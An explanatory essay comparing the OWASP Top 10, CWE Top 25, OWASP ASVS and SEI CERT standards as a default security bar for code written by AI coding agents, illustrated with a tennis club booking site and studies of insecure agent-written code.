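# Which security standard AI-written code should meet by default

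## When a request for code says nothing about security

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and edits code from instructions in ordinary language. Its users range from professional developers to people who have never written a program. Many describe only what the software should do and accept the result if it seems to work, a habit called vibe coding. A description with no security requirements is a silent request. The user hasn't said how well the program should resist attack.

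A default standard would fill that gap. It is a published security document that applies when nobody has named one. Three organisations publish the main candidates. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the OWASP Top 10 and the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes the CWE Top 25. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University publishes the SEI CERT coding standards.

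### The tennis club

Suppose a club secretary asks a coding agent to "build a booking site for our tennis club". Members should be able to sign in, book a court, look one another up in a member list and upload a receipt once they have paid their fee. The agent builds the site. Because receipts arrive as photographs, it also writes a C program that reads and shrinks the uploaded images. The secretary signs in, books Court 2 for Saturday, uploads a photo and sees everything work.

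The request didn't mention security, but the agent had to make security decisions to finish the site. It had to decide whether members can see who booked the other courts, and whether anyone with the web address can open the member list. It had to choose between storing passwords as typed and storing them as salted hashes (scrambled irreversibly, with a random value mixed in, so that a thief who copies the database cannot simply read them). It also had to decide whether to put the site's secret keys, such as the one used to sign the token that keeps a member signed in, in the source code, where anyone with a copy of the code can read them, or in the server's settings.

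An uploaded receipt can also be malformed. Its file name can point outside the upload folder, or its header can describe a small image when the data that follow belong to a huge one. Code that doesn't reject such a file will do something nobody planned.

Agents can get these decisions wrong. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 build six small web applications from prompts that never mention security. Three of the six stored passwords in plain text. Two had secrets in their source code that an attacker could use to forge a user's token or an administrator's session. The file-upload application let a user write files outside the intended folder. The model built each application only once, so the results don't establish a failure rate.

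Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, call such requirements hidden security rules. A safe program needs them, but the request doesn't mention them, and a user often sees no difference when they are missing. Violations of these rules were the most common type of flaw in the deployed AI-built applications that the researchers audited.

### Words for what can go wrong

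Security people distinguish a weakness, which is a type of mistake, from a vulnerability, which is an instance of that mistake in a particular program that an attacker can exploit. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". Suppose the agent's code for the member list's search box pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. Building queries that way is a weakness. If a stranger can type a fragment of query language into the box and get back every member's phone number, the site has a vulnerability.

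The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is MITRE's numbered catalogue of weakness types. *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), includes SQL injection (CWE-89) and out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) among its examples. The search box is an instance of the first, and the second fits the image reader. If the C program reserves memory based on the picture size in the header without checking it, then copies in more data than the space can hold, it overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses the data carefully may be able to take control of the program.

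A CVE record is a public entry for a vulnerability found in one product, and OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* gives the rule as one record per vulnerability. Deng and colleagues cite CVE-2025-48757, a record close to the tennis club's case, which concerns sites built with Lovable, an AI platform for making web applications. The sites' databases had inadequate rules about which user may read which row, so attackers could access other people's data without signing in. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

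A flaw in the tennis club's own site would probably never get a CVE record. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the organizations that assign CVE numbers should not give one to a vulnerability in a product that was never publicly available. Code that runs one club's site and that nobody else can obtain seems to fall under this rule. Statistics based on CVE records therefore mostly describe software that many people share, and largely omit one-off programs like those written in response to requests that don't mention security.

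Whether something counts as a vulnerability depends on what the program should protect. Letting every tennis club member see every booking may not be a flaw, since many clubs post the court sheet on the clubhouse wall. A threat model settles such questions in advance by stating what to protect, from whom, and which attacks count. The tennis club's might cover protecting phone numbers, passwords and receipts from strangers on the internet and nosy members, but not theft of the server. MITRE's glossary uses a related term, security policy, for the set of behaviours that are valid in a product, and describes such a policy as "generally implicit (as reflected in the code, or the programmer's assumptions)". AI-written code has no programmer to ask about assumptions, so if the request leaves out security, the policy is whatever the code does.

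Authentication verifies who a user is, and authorization determines what that user is allowed to access. The secretary's successful sign-in shows that authentication works for an honest user, but it doesn't test authorization. A signed-in member might still be able to see another member's receipt by changing the number at the end of a web address from 117 to 118.

Static analysis tools, which inspect source code automatically without running it, are good at detecting patterns such as a query built from raw input or a password in a source file. They are much less able to detect the flaw in the receipts example, because code that shows receipt 118 to the wrong member looks just like code that shows it to the right one. MITRE says automatic analysis may not easily detect flaws that depend on business rules, because the operations involved produce no clear error at the code level.

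Andročec examined twelve programs, the six above and a second version of each from a prompt with security requirements, and confirmed 75 findings. Static analysis contributed to 38 of them. The worst finding was the forged tokens that let an attacker take over any account. He confirmed it by hand, and none of the automatic scanners had identified it as an exploit.

### Why a working site proves little

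A functional test checks that the program does what the user asked for, such as showing a booking after someone books a court. A security test tries something the user never asked for, such as requesting another member's receipt or uploading a file with a false header, and checks that it does no harm. The two kinds of test check different behaviour, so a program can pass every test of one kind and fail every test of the other.

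In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write the function in Django, a widely used web framework, that compares a typed password with the stored one. The agent's version gave correct answers, so it would pass any functional test. But when there was no usable password to compare, it returned immediately, whereas the secure version runs a dummy comparison so that every answer takes about the same time. An attacker can use the difference in response times to work out which usernames exist.

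The example comes from a benchmark of 186 feature requests in open-source Python projects. Each request is for a feature that human programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability. The best-performing combination was Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, running in the agent framework SWE-agent. Of its solutions, 57% passed the functional tests, but only 11.8% also passed the security tests. The feature descriptions contained no security guidance, though the agents received a short general reminder to consider security.

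Newer models write far more code that works, but much of it still fails security tests. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks in seven programming languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each specification describes only functionality. Six agents from 2026 passed the hidden functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but passed both the functional and the security tests on only 16.4% to 25.1%.

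Every task involves code where a vulnerability is already known to have occurred, and the researchers favoured difficult cases when drawing tasks from public CVE records. The figures are therefore not estimates for an ordinary site such as a tennis club's booking system, where much of the code has little security risk. They do show that, where security is at stake, passing functional tests is very weak evidence that code is secure.

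More functional testing does not help either. In one task, the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded archives. It wrote its own functional checks, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and expanded the checks from 27 to 33. The rebuilt service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded text with a loader that lets the file's author choose which program objects to create. Two other models used the safe loader from the same library and passed every test.

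The agents' success rate depended on the type of danger, which matters for the choice of a standard. Wu and colleagues pooled the results of the six agents and found working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, the type of mistake that threatens the image reader. The figure was 18.3% for access by the wrong person and 0.7%, or one success in 144 attempts, for exposure of information. They suggest that a good agent includes a memory check unasked because it is part of writing code carefully, while who may see what is a policy that the specification never states.

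If nobody says who may see what, a test that penalizes wrong guesses can be unfair to agents, because it partly measures how well they guess. This objection is reasonable for some policies, such as who can see bookings, but much weaker for receipts, which hardly any club would want strangers to read. In either case, the remedy is to state the missing policy before the agent starts, and a default standard can supply part of it.

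### Four kinds of document

The four candidates differ in kind, and much confusion comes from using one kind as though it were another.

The OWASP Top 10 lists ten broad categories of risk in web applications, including access control. It would alert the agent to consider who may see a receipt, but it wouldn't specify what the site must do. In its guidance to the 2021 edition, OWASP describes the list as "primarily an awareness document" and as the bare minimum for anyone who wants a coding standard.

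The CWE Top 25 is a list of weakness types that MITRE ranks each year using CVE records of past flaws. A programmer can learn from it that out-of-bounds writes deserve attention in a C program, but it does not specify how a finished image reader should behave.

The ASVS is OWASP's numbered list of requirements for web applications, grouped into three levels of strictness. Each requirement describes a property that a reviewer can check in the finished program, such as how it stores passwords.

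The SEI CERT coding standards are sets of rules for writing code in specific languages, such as C, including how to handle memory and numbers. Each rule has a priority score. The standards apply directly to the image reader, but they don't determine whether the member list should be public.

### What a default standard has to pass

A default security standard applies when nobody has chosen one, often for a user who cannot read the code. It is therefore reasonable to hold the default to five tests, while a standard chosen for a particular project only has to suit that project.

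The default security standard has to fit the program. This is already hard in the tennis club example, because the site is a web application and the image reader is a C program, and a document about sign-in pages contains little about memory safety.

A reviewer must be able to judge whether each item is met. Andročec's longer prompt, for example, required storing passwords only as salted hashes with an accepted algorithm. Anyone with access to the code can check that, including a second agent. By contrast, OWASP says that "insecure design", a category of the 2021 Top 10, is beyond the scope of most forms of testing. An agent told to avoid insecure design can't tell when it has done so, and neither can the secretary.

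Stability between versions matters because a default ends up in configuration files and contracts, and people will compare this year's check with last year's. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a review of the list by the security firm NVISO, describes categories that have grown broader over the years, until half of them cover more than 30 CWE entries each. The set of categories also changes. Andročec sorted his findings by the 2021 edition, which has a separate category for tricking a server into fetching an address of the attacker's choice. The categories that Deng and colleagues used match the 2025 edition and include no such entry, so the counts in the two studies are not directly comparable.

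The effort spent on security has to be in proportion to what the program protects. Writing safer code often takes little effort, but checking it can take a lot. Andročec's study needed targeted manual testing for the forged tokens, which he describes as effort-intensive. A club with a few hundred members cannot pay for a week of such testing and will not follow a default that assumes it can.

Finally, the people who rely on the code should recognise the standard. The club's members and its insurer did not write the request, and a private checklist from the agent's maker would mean nothing to them, even if it were excellent. MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, a catalogue page on a draft of the newest edition, lists customers among the Top 10's audiences and presents the list as a way for them to ask developers for "minimum expectations for secure code".

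No candidate is likely to do equally well on all five. Organisations have treated the Top 10 as a de facto standard since 2003, so it does well on recognition, but its publisher warns that its items are hard to test.

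## The OWASP Top 10 and the CWE Top 25 as a minimum

A company could write its coding agent's security default in one line, such as "avoid the OWASP Top 10" or "no CWE Top 25 weaknesses". Both lists are short, and many developers have heard of them. But a default written that way only works if somebody can look at the finished tennis club site and say whether it passes.

### The ten categories of 2025

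The current Top 10 is the eighth edition, which OWASP released as a draft in November 2025 (eSecurity Planet, *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*, 2025). The ten categories below come from OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), and the examples apply each one to the tennis club.

| Category | Example on the club's site |
|---|---|
| A01 Broken Access Control | A member opens someone else's receipt by changing a number in the web address |
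| A02 Security Misconfiguration | The administrator's account still has its factory password |
| A03 Software Supply Chain Failures | The agent installs a package that an attacker has tampered with |
| A04 Cryptographic Failures | Phone numbers travel over an unencrypted connection |
| A05 Injection | The search box pastes typed text into a database query |
| A06 Insecure Design | Nobody planned a limit on how many courts one member can hold |
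| A07 Authentication Failures | A stranger can guess passwords without limit |
| A08 Software or Data Integrity Failures | The site installs an update without checking who made it |
| A09 Security Logging & Alerting Failures | Three hundred failed sign-ins in a second raise no alarm |
| A10 Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions | An error halfway through sign-in leaves the visitor signed in |

Eight of the ten categories come from test data. Security firms and makers of scanning tools gave OWASP results for more than 2.8 million applications. For each weakness type, OWASP counts the applications that had it at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. It ignores repeats because scanners report every one, while human testers tend to report a flaw once. OWASP also uses about 175,000 CVE records to estimate how easily attackers can exploit each weakness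 and how much harm results. Partly for this reason, the order of the categories doesn't follow incidence. Cryptographic failures, found in 3.80% of applications on average, rank below misconfiguration, at 3.00%.

The other two categories come from a survey of practitioners, which 221 people answered, according to the technology company Kapernikov. OWASP holds a survey because test data describe the past. Weeks or years can pass between the discovery of a new kind of flaw and when tools can test for it at scale. The respondents voted in supply chain failures, which hardly appear in the data, and logging and alerting failures.

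Judgement also helped decide the tenth place. In Stack Overflow's podcast interview *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026), Tanya Janca, one of the list's lead authors, says that mishandling of exceptional conditions had almost exactly tied with lack of application resilience (a program's inability to stay up or recover after a failure). Janca argued that better error handling would solve most resilience problems, but not the reverse, and her colleagues agreed. The argument is sensible, but a different team could have chosen the other category from the same numbers.

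Each OWASP category covers many weakness types, with 248 across the ten. Broken access control covers 40, the most that OWASP allows in a category, including server-side request forgery, the address-fetching trick that had its own category in 2021. Preventing that trick means restricting the addresses the server will contact, while protecting the receipts means checking, on every request, that the receipt belongs to the member who asked for it. An agent could do either task perfectly and omit the other.

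OWASP uses broad categories for two reasons. Some weaknesses don't exist in some programming languages, so a list of ten individual CWEs would be partly irrelevant to many teams. Testers also file the same flaw under different CWE numbers. Both are good reasons in a training course, but broad categories make it harder for a reviewer to decide whether a program passes or fails.

The data probably also understate access control problems. OWASP reports that, on average, 3.73% of tested applications had such a weakness, and says that its data mostly reflect what the industry can test automatically. Janca recalls a penetration tester, hired by companies to attack their systems, who has found broken authorization in every programming interface she ever tested. This is a secondhand account of one specialist's experience with a particular kind of software, but the gap between 3.73% and 100% is hard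 to explain unless the automatic tools miss a great deal.

### The Top 10 as a pass mark

In its 2021 guidance, OWASP rates the Top 10 as a "bare minimum" for coding standards, code review and penetration testing, and as only occasionally useful for unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. It recommends the ASVS instead for all four.

OWASP's warning that the Top 10's items are hard to test is a reason not to read "bare minimum" as a recommendation to use the list as a default. For example, a static analysis tool can detect that a program keeps no log, but it may be unable to tell whether a log records the events that matter. To find out whether anyone would respond to an alarm, an assessor has to interview staff and look at past incidents. OWASP therefore discourages any claim of full coverage of the Top 10, "because it's simply untrue".

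Insecure Design is the hardest category to test. It ranked fourth in 2021 and ranks sixth in 2025. The page *Insecure Design* quotes OWASP's 2021 definition, "missing or ineffective control design", which separates design flaws from coding mistakes. Perfect code can't fix an insecure design, because the design never included the protection the program needed.

Suppose one member of the tennis club books every court on every Saturday until Christmas. The code did what it should, since nobody had asked for a limit. If the club has three hundred members, the design lacks a control against abuse, but if it has twelve members and six courts, the missing limit may be harmless. A reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the missing limit is a flaw, because that depends on the threat model, and there is no threat model when the request doesn't mention security.

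The category can't be used to label findings either. MITRE's catalogue lists it as *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025*, but MITRE prohibits using the entry's number for a real vulnerability. The entry groups weaknesses, and a finding has to be labelled with a weakness itself. So "no insecure design" is a useful reminder to think about abuse before writing code, but it isn't a check that can be completed.

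### OWASP's note on AI-generated code

The 2025 OWASP Top 10 has a "next steps" section for problems that didn't make the list. It covers lack of application resilience, memory management failures, and X03:2025, "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code ('Vibe Coding')". In longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, Janca says the team had no data showing that AI-generated code causes significantly more risk than human-written code, and added X03 because of community feedback and professional experience.

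Janca said on the podcast that when she proposed the note, her colleagues answered that there was "literally zero data in our data set that supports this". They were nervous because in 2017 the community had rejected a version of the list, partly for lack of data and partly because one entry seemed to promote a team member's product. Janca won them over by suggesting that the note admit the lack of data.

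The data set could hardly have settled the question. According to Stack Overflow's interview, contributors supply anonymised test reports and tool results. These can show that an application has an injection flaw, but not whether the faulty line came from a developer, an AI assistant or a third-party package. Janca would like companies' reports on their own security incidents, which could answer this, but many companies never write them and those that do are reluctant to share them. The missing evidence therefore gives little reason to think AI-generated code is either safe or unsafe.

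Her own evidence is anecdotal. She had an AI assistant translate 80 teaching examples for a client who used a different programming framework, and ran out of time to check them all. She discovered in front of the client that the assistant had removed her error handling and made the program print internal error details on the screen. She spotted the mistake at once because she teaches the subject, and she wondered what would happen to someone who couldn't.

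X03's advice doesn't help the club secretary much, because it tells developers to read and fully understand AI-generated code, which the secretary can't do. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* has some advice that an agent could follow by itself, such as verifying every suggested package before installing it. AI assistants often suggest packages that don't exist, and attackers register malicious packages under the invented names.

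### How MITRE calculates the Top 25

The Top 25 comes from a formula. For the 2025 list, MITRE analysed 39,080 CVE records from the period between 1 June 2024 and 1 June 2025. A record usually carries one or more CWE labels that identify the type of mistake behind the vulnerability. It also usually has a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) combines the two:

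- Frequency = (records with this weakness − fewest for any weakness) / (most for any weakness − fewest)
- Severity = (average CVSS score for this weakness − lowest in the data) / (highest in the data − lowest)
- Score = frequency × severity × 100

Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies them, a weakness has to be both common and harmful to rank high.

In an invented example, the rarest weakness has 1 record and the most common has 8,001, while severity runs from 2.0 to 10.0. A weakness with 1,001 records and an average severity of 8.0 then has a frequency of 1,000/8,000, or 0.125, and a severity of 6/8, or 0.75. Its score is 0.125 × 0.75 × 100, or about 9.4, which would rank sixth on the 2025 list.

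Halving the number of records to 501 would lower the score to 4.7 and move the weakness down to seventeenth. Raising its average severity from 8.0 to 9.0 would take the original score only to 10.9 and leave it sixth. Counts differ far more between weaknesses than average severities do, so the counts largely determine the order.

The real scores are consistent with this. The network security company Agilicus lists them in *Why we are still patching the same vulnerabilities we were twenty years ago* (2025). Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run the attacker's script in another visitor's browser, scored 60.38. It is almost certainly the most common weakness in the data, which would make its frequency 1, so its score would reflect severity alone. If CVSS scores in the data ran from 0 to 10, its average CVSS score would be about 6.0, which is only moderately severe.

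The table combines these scores with ranks from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The last column counts CVE records that also appear in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers have used.

| 2025 | Weakness | 2024 | Score | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 1 | 60.38 | 7 |
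| 2 | SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3 | 28.72 | 4 |
| 3 | Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352) | 4 | 13.64 | 0 |
| 4 | Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 9 | 13.28 | 0 |
| 5 | Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 2 | 12.68 | 12 |
| 6 | Path traversal (CWE-22) | 5 | 8.99 | 10 |
| 7 | Use after free (CWE-416) | 8 | 8.47 | 14 |
| 8 | Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 6 | 7.88 | 3 |
| 9 | OS command injection (CWE-78) | 7 | 7.85 | 20 |
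| 10 | Code injection (CWE-94) | 11 | 7.57 | 7 |
| 11 | Classic buffer overflow (CWE-120) | not ranked | 6.96 | 0 |
| 12 | Upload of dangerous file types (CWE-434) | 10 | 6.87 | 4 |
| 13 | NULL pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 21 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 14 | Stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) | not ranked | 5.75 | 4 |
| 15 | Deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) | 16 | 5.23 | 11 |
| 16 | Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) | not ranked | 5.21 | 6 |
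| 17 | Incorrect authorization (CWE-863) | 18 | 4.14 | 4 |
| 18 | Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 12 | 4.09 | 2 |
| 19 | Improper access control (CWE-284) | not ranked | 4.07 | 1 |
| 20 | Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | 17 | 4.01 | 1 |
| 21 | Missing authentication for a critical function (CWE-306) | 25 | 3.47 | 11 |
| 22 | Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | 19 | 3.36 | 0 |
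| 23 | Command injection (CWE-77) | 13 | 3.15 | 2 |
| 24 | Authorization bypass through a user-controlled key (CWE-639) | 30 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 25 | Allocation of resources without limits (CWE-770) | 26 | 2.54 | 0 |

The ranking is only as accurate as the labels on the records. MITRE flagged 9,468 records, 24% of the total, because their labels looked too vague or possibly wrong, and sent them to the organisations that had published them, which confirmed or corrected 2,459. MITRE's staff reviewed some of the others, and a language model suggested more exact labels for the organisations to consider.

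The 2025 list is still the current one. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announces no 2026 list as of 28 October, but the 2025 list did not come out until December.

### Entries and exits in 2025

Six weaknesses left the Top 25 in 2025: improper authentication, hard-coded credentials, improper privilege management, integer overflow, uncontrolled resource consumption and a general entry for memory errors. Most of them probably left for reasons other than programmers making these mistakes less often.

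CWE entries form a hierarchy from general weaknesses to specific ones. Before 2025, MITRE converted every label to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses. If a record's label wasn't in the set, MITRE counted the record under the nearest more general entry that was. In 2025, it began counting each record under its original label. General entries no longer included records labeled with more specific weaknesses, and specific entries appeared in the ranking for the first time.

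MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives improper privilege management (CWE-269) as an example. It had 219 records under the new method. The old method, which also counted the records of more specific related weaknesses, would have given it 633, probably enough to stay on the list. MITRE thinks the new method may also explain most of the other large falls, though not the one for integer overflow.

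The six weaknesses new to the list need the same caution. MITRE had never ranked four of them before because they weren't in the simplified set. Three of those four are buffer overflows, the kind of memory error that threatens the image reader. The change in counting is enough to explain their appearance, so the ranking gives no reason to think that buffer overflows became more common. Agilicus, however, treats them as the return of an old problem and blames ageing languages and code.

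Under a default that reads "no Top 25 weaknesses", the same code can therefore fail against one year's list and pass against the next. Suppose the agent writes the key that signs members' sign-in tokens into the tennis club's source code. The site fails against the 2024 list for hard-coded credentials but passes against the 2025 list if checked by CWE number, even though the key is just as dangerous.

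On a strict reading, the 2025 list still covers the hard-coded key, because hard-coded credentials and improper authentication both fall under improper access control (CWE-284) in the hierarchy, and CWE-284 joined the list at number 19. The default would therefore have to specify whether banning an entry also bans everything beneath it. If it does, number 19 covers nearly every mistake with sign-ins and permissions, and the reviewer again has a category as broad as OWASP's. MITRE says that entries at this most general level are rarely useful for identifying the cause of a vulnerability.

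Naming the year in the default would stop the rules from changing without notice, but it would also keep that year's gaps for as long as the default stood. The 2025 calculation ranked 571 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025), so a ban on the first 25 leaves 546 without a rule. The six weaknesses that left the list are all still in the top 40, and MITRE advises people making risk decisions to consider those too.

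### The case for a short list

The best argument for either list is that people will use it. A developer can read 25 names in a few minutes, and all of them fit in an agent's standing instructions. The lists also have official or quasi-official backing. CISA released the Top 25 with a federally sponsored institute run by MITRE. CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) links the list to two agency campaigns, Secure by Design for software makers and Secure by Demand for buyers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) names procurement teams among the intended readers. A buyer can cite the list in a contract without explaining where it came from.

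Checking against the CWE Top 25 would also catch mistakes on the tennis club's site. The search box that pastes text into a query is number 2 on the list, the image reader that writes past the end of its memory is number 5, and the uploaded file name that points outside its folder is number 6. The missing check on who can open receipt 118 is number 24. Kimi-K3's unsafe way of loading uploaded text, in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, is number 15. An agent that checked its work against these five entries would produce a much safer site. For most of them, a reviewer can point to the line of code that is wrong.

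To check code for other entries, a reviewer needs information that isn't in the Top 25. For example, a reviewer can see that a club's member list has no authorization check, but whether this is a case of missing authorization (number 4) depends on whether the club wants the list to be public.

Being well known is also a weaker advantage than it seems. Janca told Stack Overflow that when she asks at companies who has had training in secure coding, almost nobody raises a hand. Developers can recognize a list's name without knowing how to avoid the flaws on it. A list's fame among developers also doesn't show whether naming it in a prompt changes the code an agent writes.

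CISA's bulletin says the list identifies the most critical weaknesses that adversaries exploit. MITRE tested something close to this claim by applying the same formula to only the 182 records in the data that also appear in the KEV catalogue. The resulting order, given in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), is very different. OS command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the server, rises from ninth to first, and missing authentication for a critical function rises from 21st to fourth. Cross-site scripting falls from first to tenth, while SQL injection, cross-site request forgery and missing authorization drop out of the top ten.

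Replacing one list with the other would be a mistake, however. The KEV ranking rests on few records. The weakness in eleventh place had only four, and MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026) warns that a single record can change the order from there on. The catalogue may also miss attacks that leave few traces. For example, a request for another member's receipt looks like any other request unless the monitoring software can check who owns the receipt. Neither ranking measures danger directly, because reported flaws partly reflect what scanners find easily and known attacks partly reflect what defenders can detect.

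### Software that never gets a CVE record

A site built for one club will hardly ever have a CVE record, so the Top 25 reflects other people's software. Seven of the 25 entries are memory errors: out-of-bounds write and read, use after free, NULL pointer dereference and three buffer overflows. They matter for the C program that reads images. A booking site written in Python or JavaScript will have almost none of these errors in its own code, because the language manages memory itself, so more than a quarter of the list is of little use for it.

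The 2025 CWE Top 25 omits some mistakes that agents make. In applications generated from prompts without security requirements, Andročec found plain-text passwords, secrets in source code, and files written outside the upload folder. Only the last of these has a specific entry on the list. A reviewer could try to file the passwords under number 20, exposure of sensitive information, but an agent couldn't tell from that name that it should hash them.

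The formula also counts records, not affected programs. The Lovable vulnerability affected many sites but has one CVE record, so it counts the same in the frequency calculation as a minor flaw in an obscure product with its own record. The way publishers label records also affects the ranking. A single organisation had issued 1,884 of the records that MITRE selected for review, and it often attached both a specific label and the general one above it, which distorted the ranking until MITRE removed the duplicates.

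Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the order of the Top 25 is a poor guide to where agents need help. Their agents handled memory errors far better than exposure of information, but the list ranks out-of-bounds writes fifth and exposure of information twentieth. An agent that worked down the list in order would put its early effort into some of the weaknesses it already handles best. The results can't supply a better ranking, because they measure how often agents fail when a danger is present, not how often the danger arises.

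OWASP's data come closer to the tennis club's case because they include custom software. Janca explains that the team counts weakness types rather than CVE records because each custom application is different. But the applications in the data still belong mostly to organisations that use security firms or scanning tools, and a club secretary is unlikely to use either. Of the two lists, the Top 10 is still the better guide to what to think about for a small web application, though the Top 25 is better for naming a specific mistake once a reviewer has found it.

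## The OWASP ASVS and its three levels

Unlike the Top 10, the ASVS describes what a finished site should do. Each of its requirements begins with "Verify that". For the tennis club's search box, it requires that database queries "use parameterized queries" or an equivalent protection. A parameterized query passes the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs the text as a command. A reviewer can check this by reading the code behind the search box.

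### Chapters, numbers and levels

OWASP released the current version, 5.0.0, on 30 May 2025. It has 17 chapters and 345 requirements, each assigned to one of three levels. The levels are cumulative, so a site at L2 must also meet the L1 requirements. The table shows how many requirements each level adds, based on Glama's *asvs_official.json*, a copy of OWASP's list in a directory of tools for AI agents.

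| Chapter | L1 | Added at L2 | Added at L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 Encoding and Sanitization | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| V2 Validation and Business Logic | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| V3 Web Frontend Security | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| V4 API and Web Service | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| V5 File Handling | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| V6 Authentication | 13 | 22 | 12 |
| V7 Session Management | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| V8 Authorization | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| V9 Self-contained Tokens | 4 | 3 | 0 |
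| V10 OAuth and OIDC | 5 | 24 | 7 |
| V11 Cryptography | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| V12 Secure Communication | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| V13 Configuration | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| V14 Data Protection | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| V15 Secure Coding and Architecture | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| V16 Security Logging and Error Handling | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| V17 WebRTC | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| All chapters | 70 | 183 | 92 |

A site therefore has to meet 70 requirements for L1, 253 for L2 and 345 for L3, except any that don't apply to it. The tennis club's site doesn't use OAuth or OIDC, which are protocols for signing in through another company's service, or WebRTC, which carries live audio and video between browsers. That leaves at most 65 requirements for L1, 217 for L2 and 297 for L3.

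A requirement's number gives its chapter, section and place in the section. For example, 1.2.5 is the fifth requirement in section 2 (injection) of chapter 1. OWASP recommends including the version, as in v5.0.0-1.2.5, because numbers can change between versions and a number without a version refers to the latest one.

The number of the rule that protects the club's receipts has already changed. In version 4.0.3, which OWASP's *Operation Level Access Control* reproduces, 4.2.1 required software to stop users from reading or changing other people's records. In version 5.0.0, that rule is 8.2.2, and 4.2.1 is about how servers work out where one web message ends and the next begins. A contract that cites "ASVS 4.2.1" without a version no longer protects the receipts.

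### Why OWASP rebalanced the levels

In version 4.0.3, L1 had 131 requirements and L3 added only 20 to L2, according to *What's New in ASVS 5.0*, an article by the software company SoftwareMill. L1 was so large because OWASP filled it with requirements that a black-box tester could check. Such a tester attacks the running site without seeing the code. OWASP's *ASVS process* describes applications at the old L1 as "completely penetration testable".

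Many teams found 131 requirements too many to start with. SoftwareMill reports that they either avoided the standard or adopted parts of it without ever completing L1. In response, the project's leaders aimed to "increase usability and lower the barrier to entry", according to OWASP's *Roadmap to version 5.0*. L1 lost almost half its requirements, while the number specific to L3 grew from about 20 to 92. More than half of the L3 requirements are new, rather than moved up from L2.

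Version 5.0 also dropped the idea that outside testing is enough to verify L1. Proper verification now needs access to internal material such as source code. This requirement is no obstacle for AI-written software, because whoever receives the agent's work normally receives the code too.

The meaning of the levels has also changed. In version 4.0, OWASP described them under the headings "First steps", "Most applications" and "High value, high assurance, or high safety". In the conference talk *What's New in ASVS v5*, Yardeni (2026), a member of the ASVS working group, says the levels are now relative and based on risk, and no longer stand for "minimum", "standard" and "advanced".

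arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, a summary on a site about software quality, describes what each level is for:

- L1 provides the first defences against the most commonly exploited vulnerabilities.
- L2 deals with less common or more complex attacks and suits most business applications with sensitive data.
- L3 adds further layers of defence for fields such as finance and healthcare.

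But arc42 still calls L1 a minimum baseline for any web application, which is hard to reconcile with Yardeni's account. The difference matters when choosing a default, because a site that meets a minimum baseline is secure enough for some purpose. If the levels only rank requirements by urgency, L1 is the work to do first, and meeting it doesn't show that a site is ready for anyone to use.

The standard has also become easier to apply to an agent's output, because its requirements now mostly concern the finished application rather than how a team produced it. Yardeni says the working group dropped requirements about architecture and, for each one that remained, asked whether an application would be less secure without it.

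The revision made the standard less stable. SoftwareMill says OWASP reworded almost every requirement and deleted some as incorrect or impractical. OWASP also removed the direct links to CWE numbers because some were ambiguous. A reviewer who finds that the site fails requirement 8.2.2 has to identify the weakness as CWE-639, number 24 in the Top 25, without a link from the standard.

### Access control at each level

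Access control shows how the requirements grow from level to level. At L1, requirement 8.2.2 limits access to "consumers with explicit permissions to specific data items", where a consumer is any person or program that uses the site.

Suppose member 42 asks for receipt 118. Code that fails the requirement looks the receipt up by its number alone:

`SELECT file FROM receipts WHERE id = 118`

Code that meets it also checks the owner:

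`SELECT file FROM receipts WHERE id = 118 AND member_id = 42`

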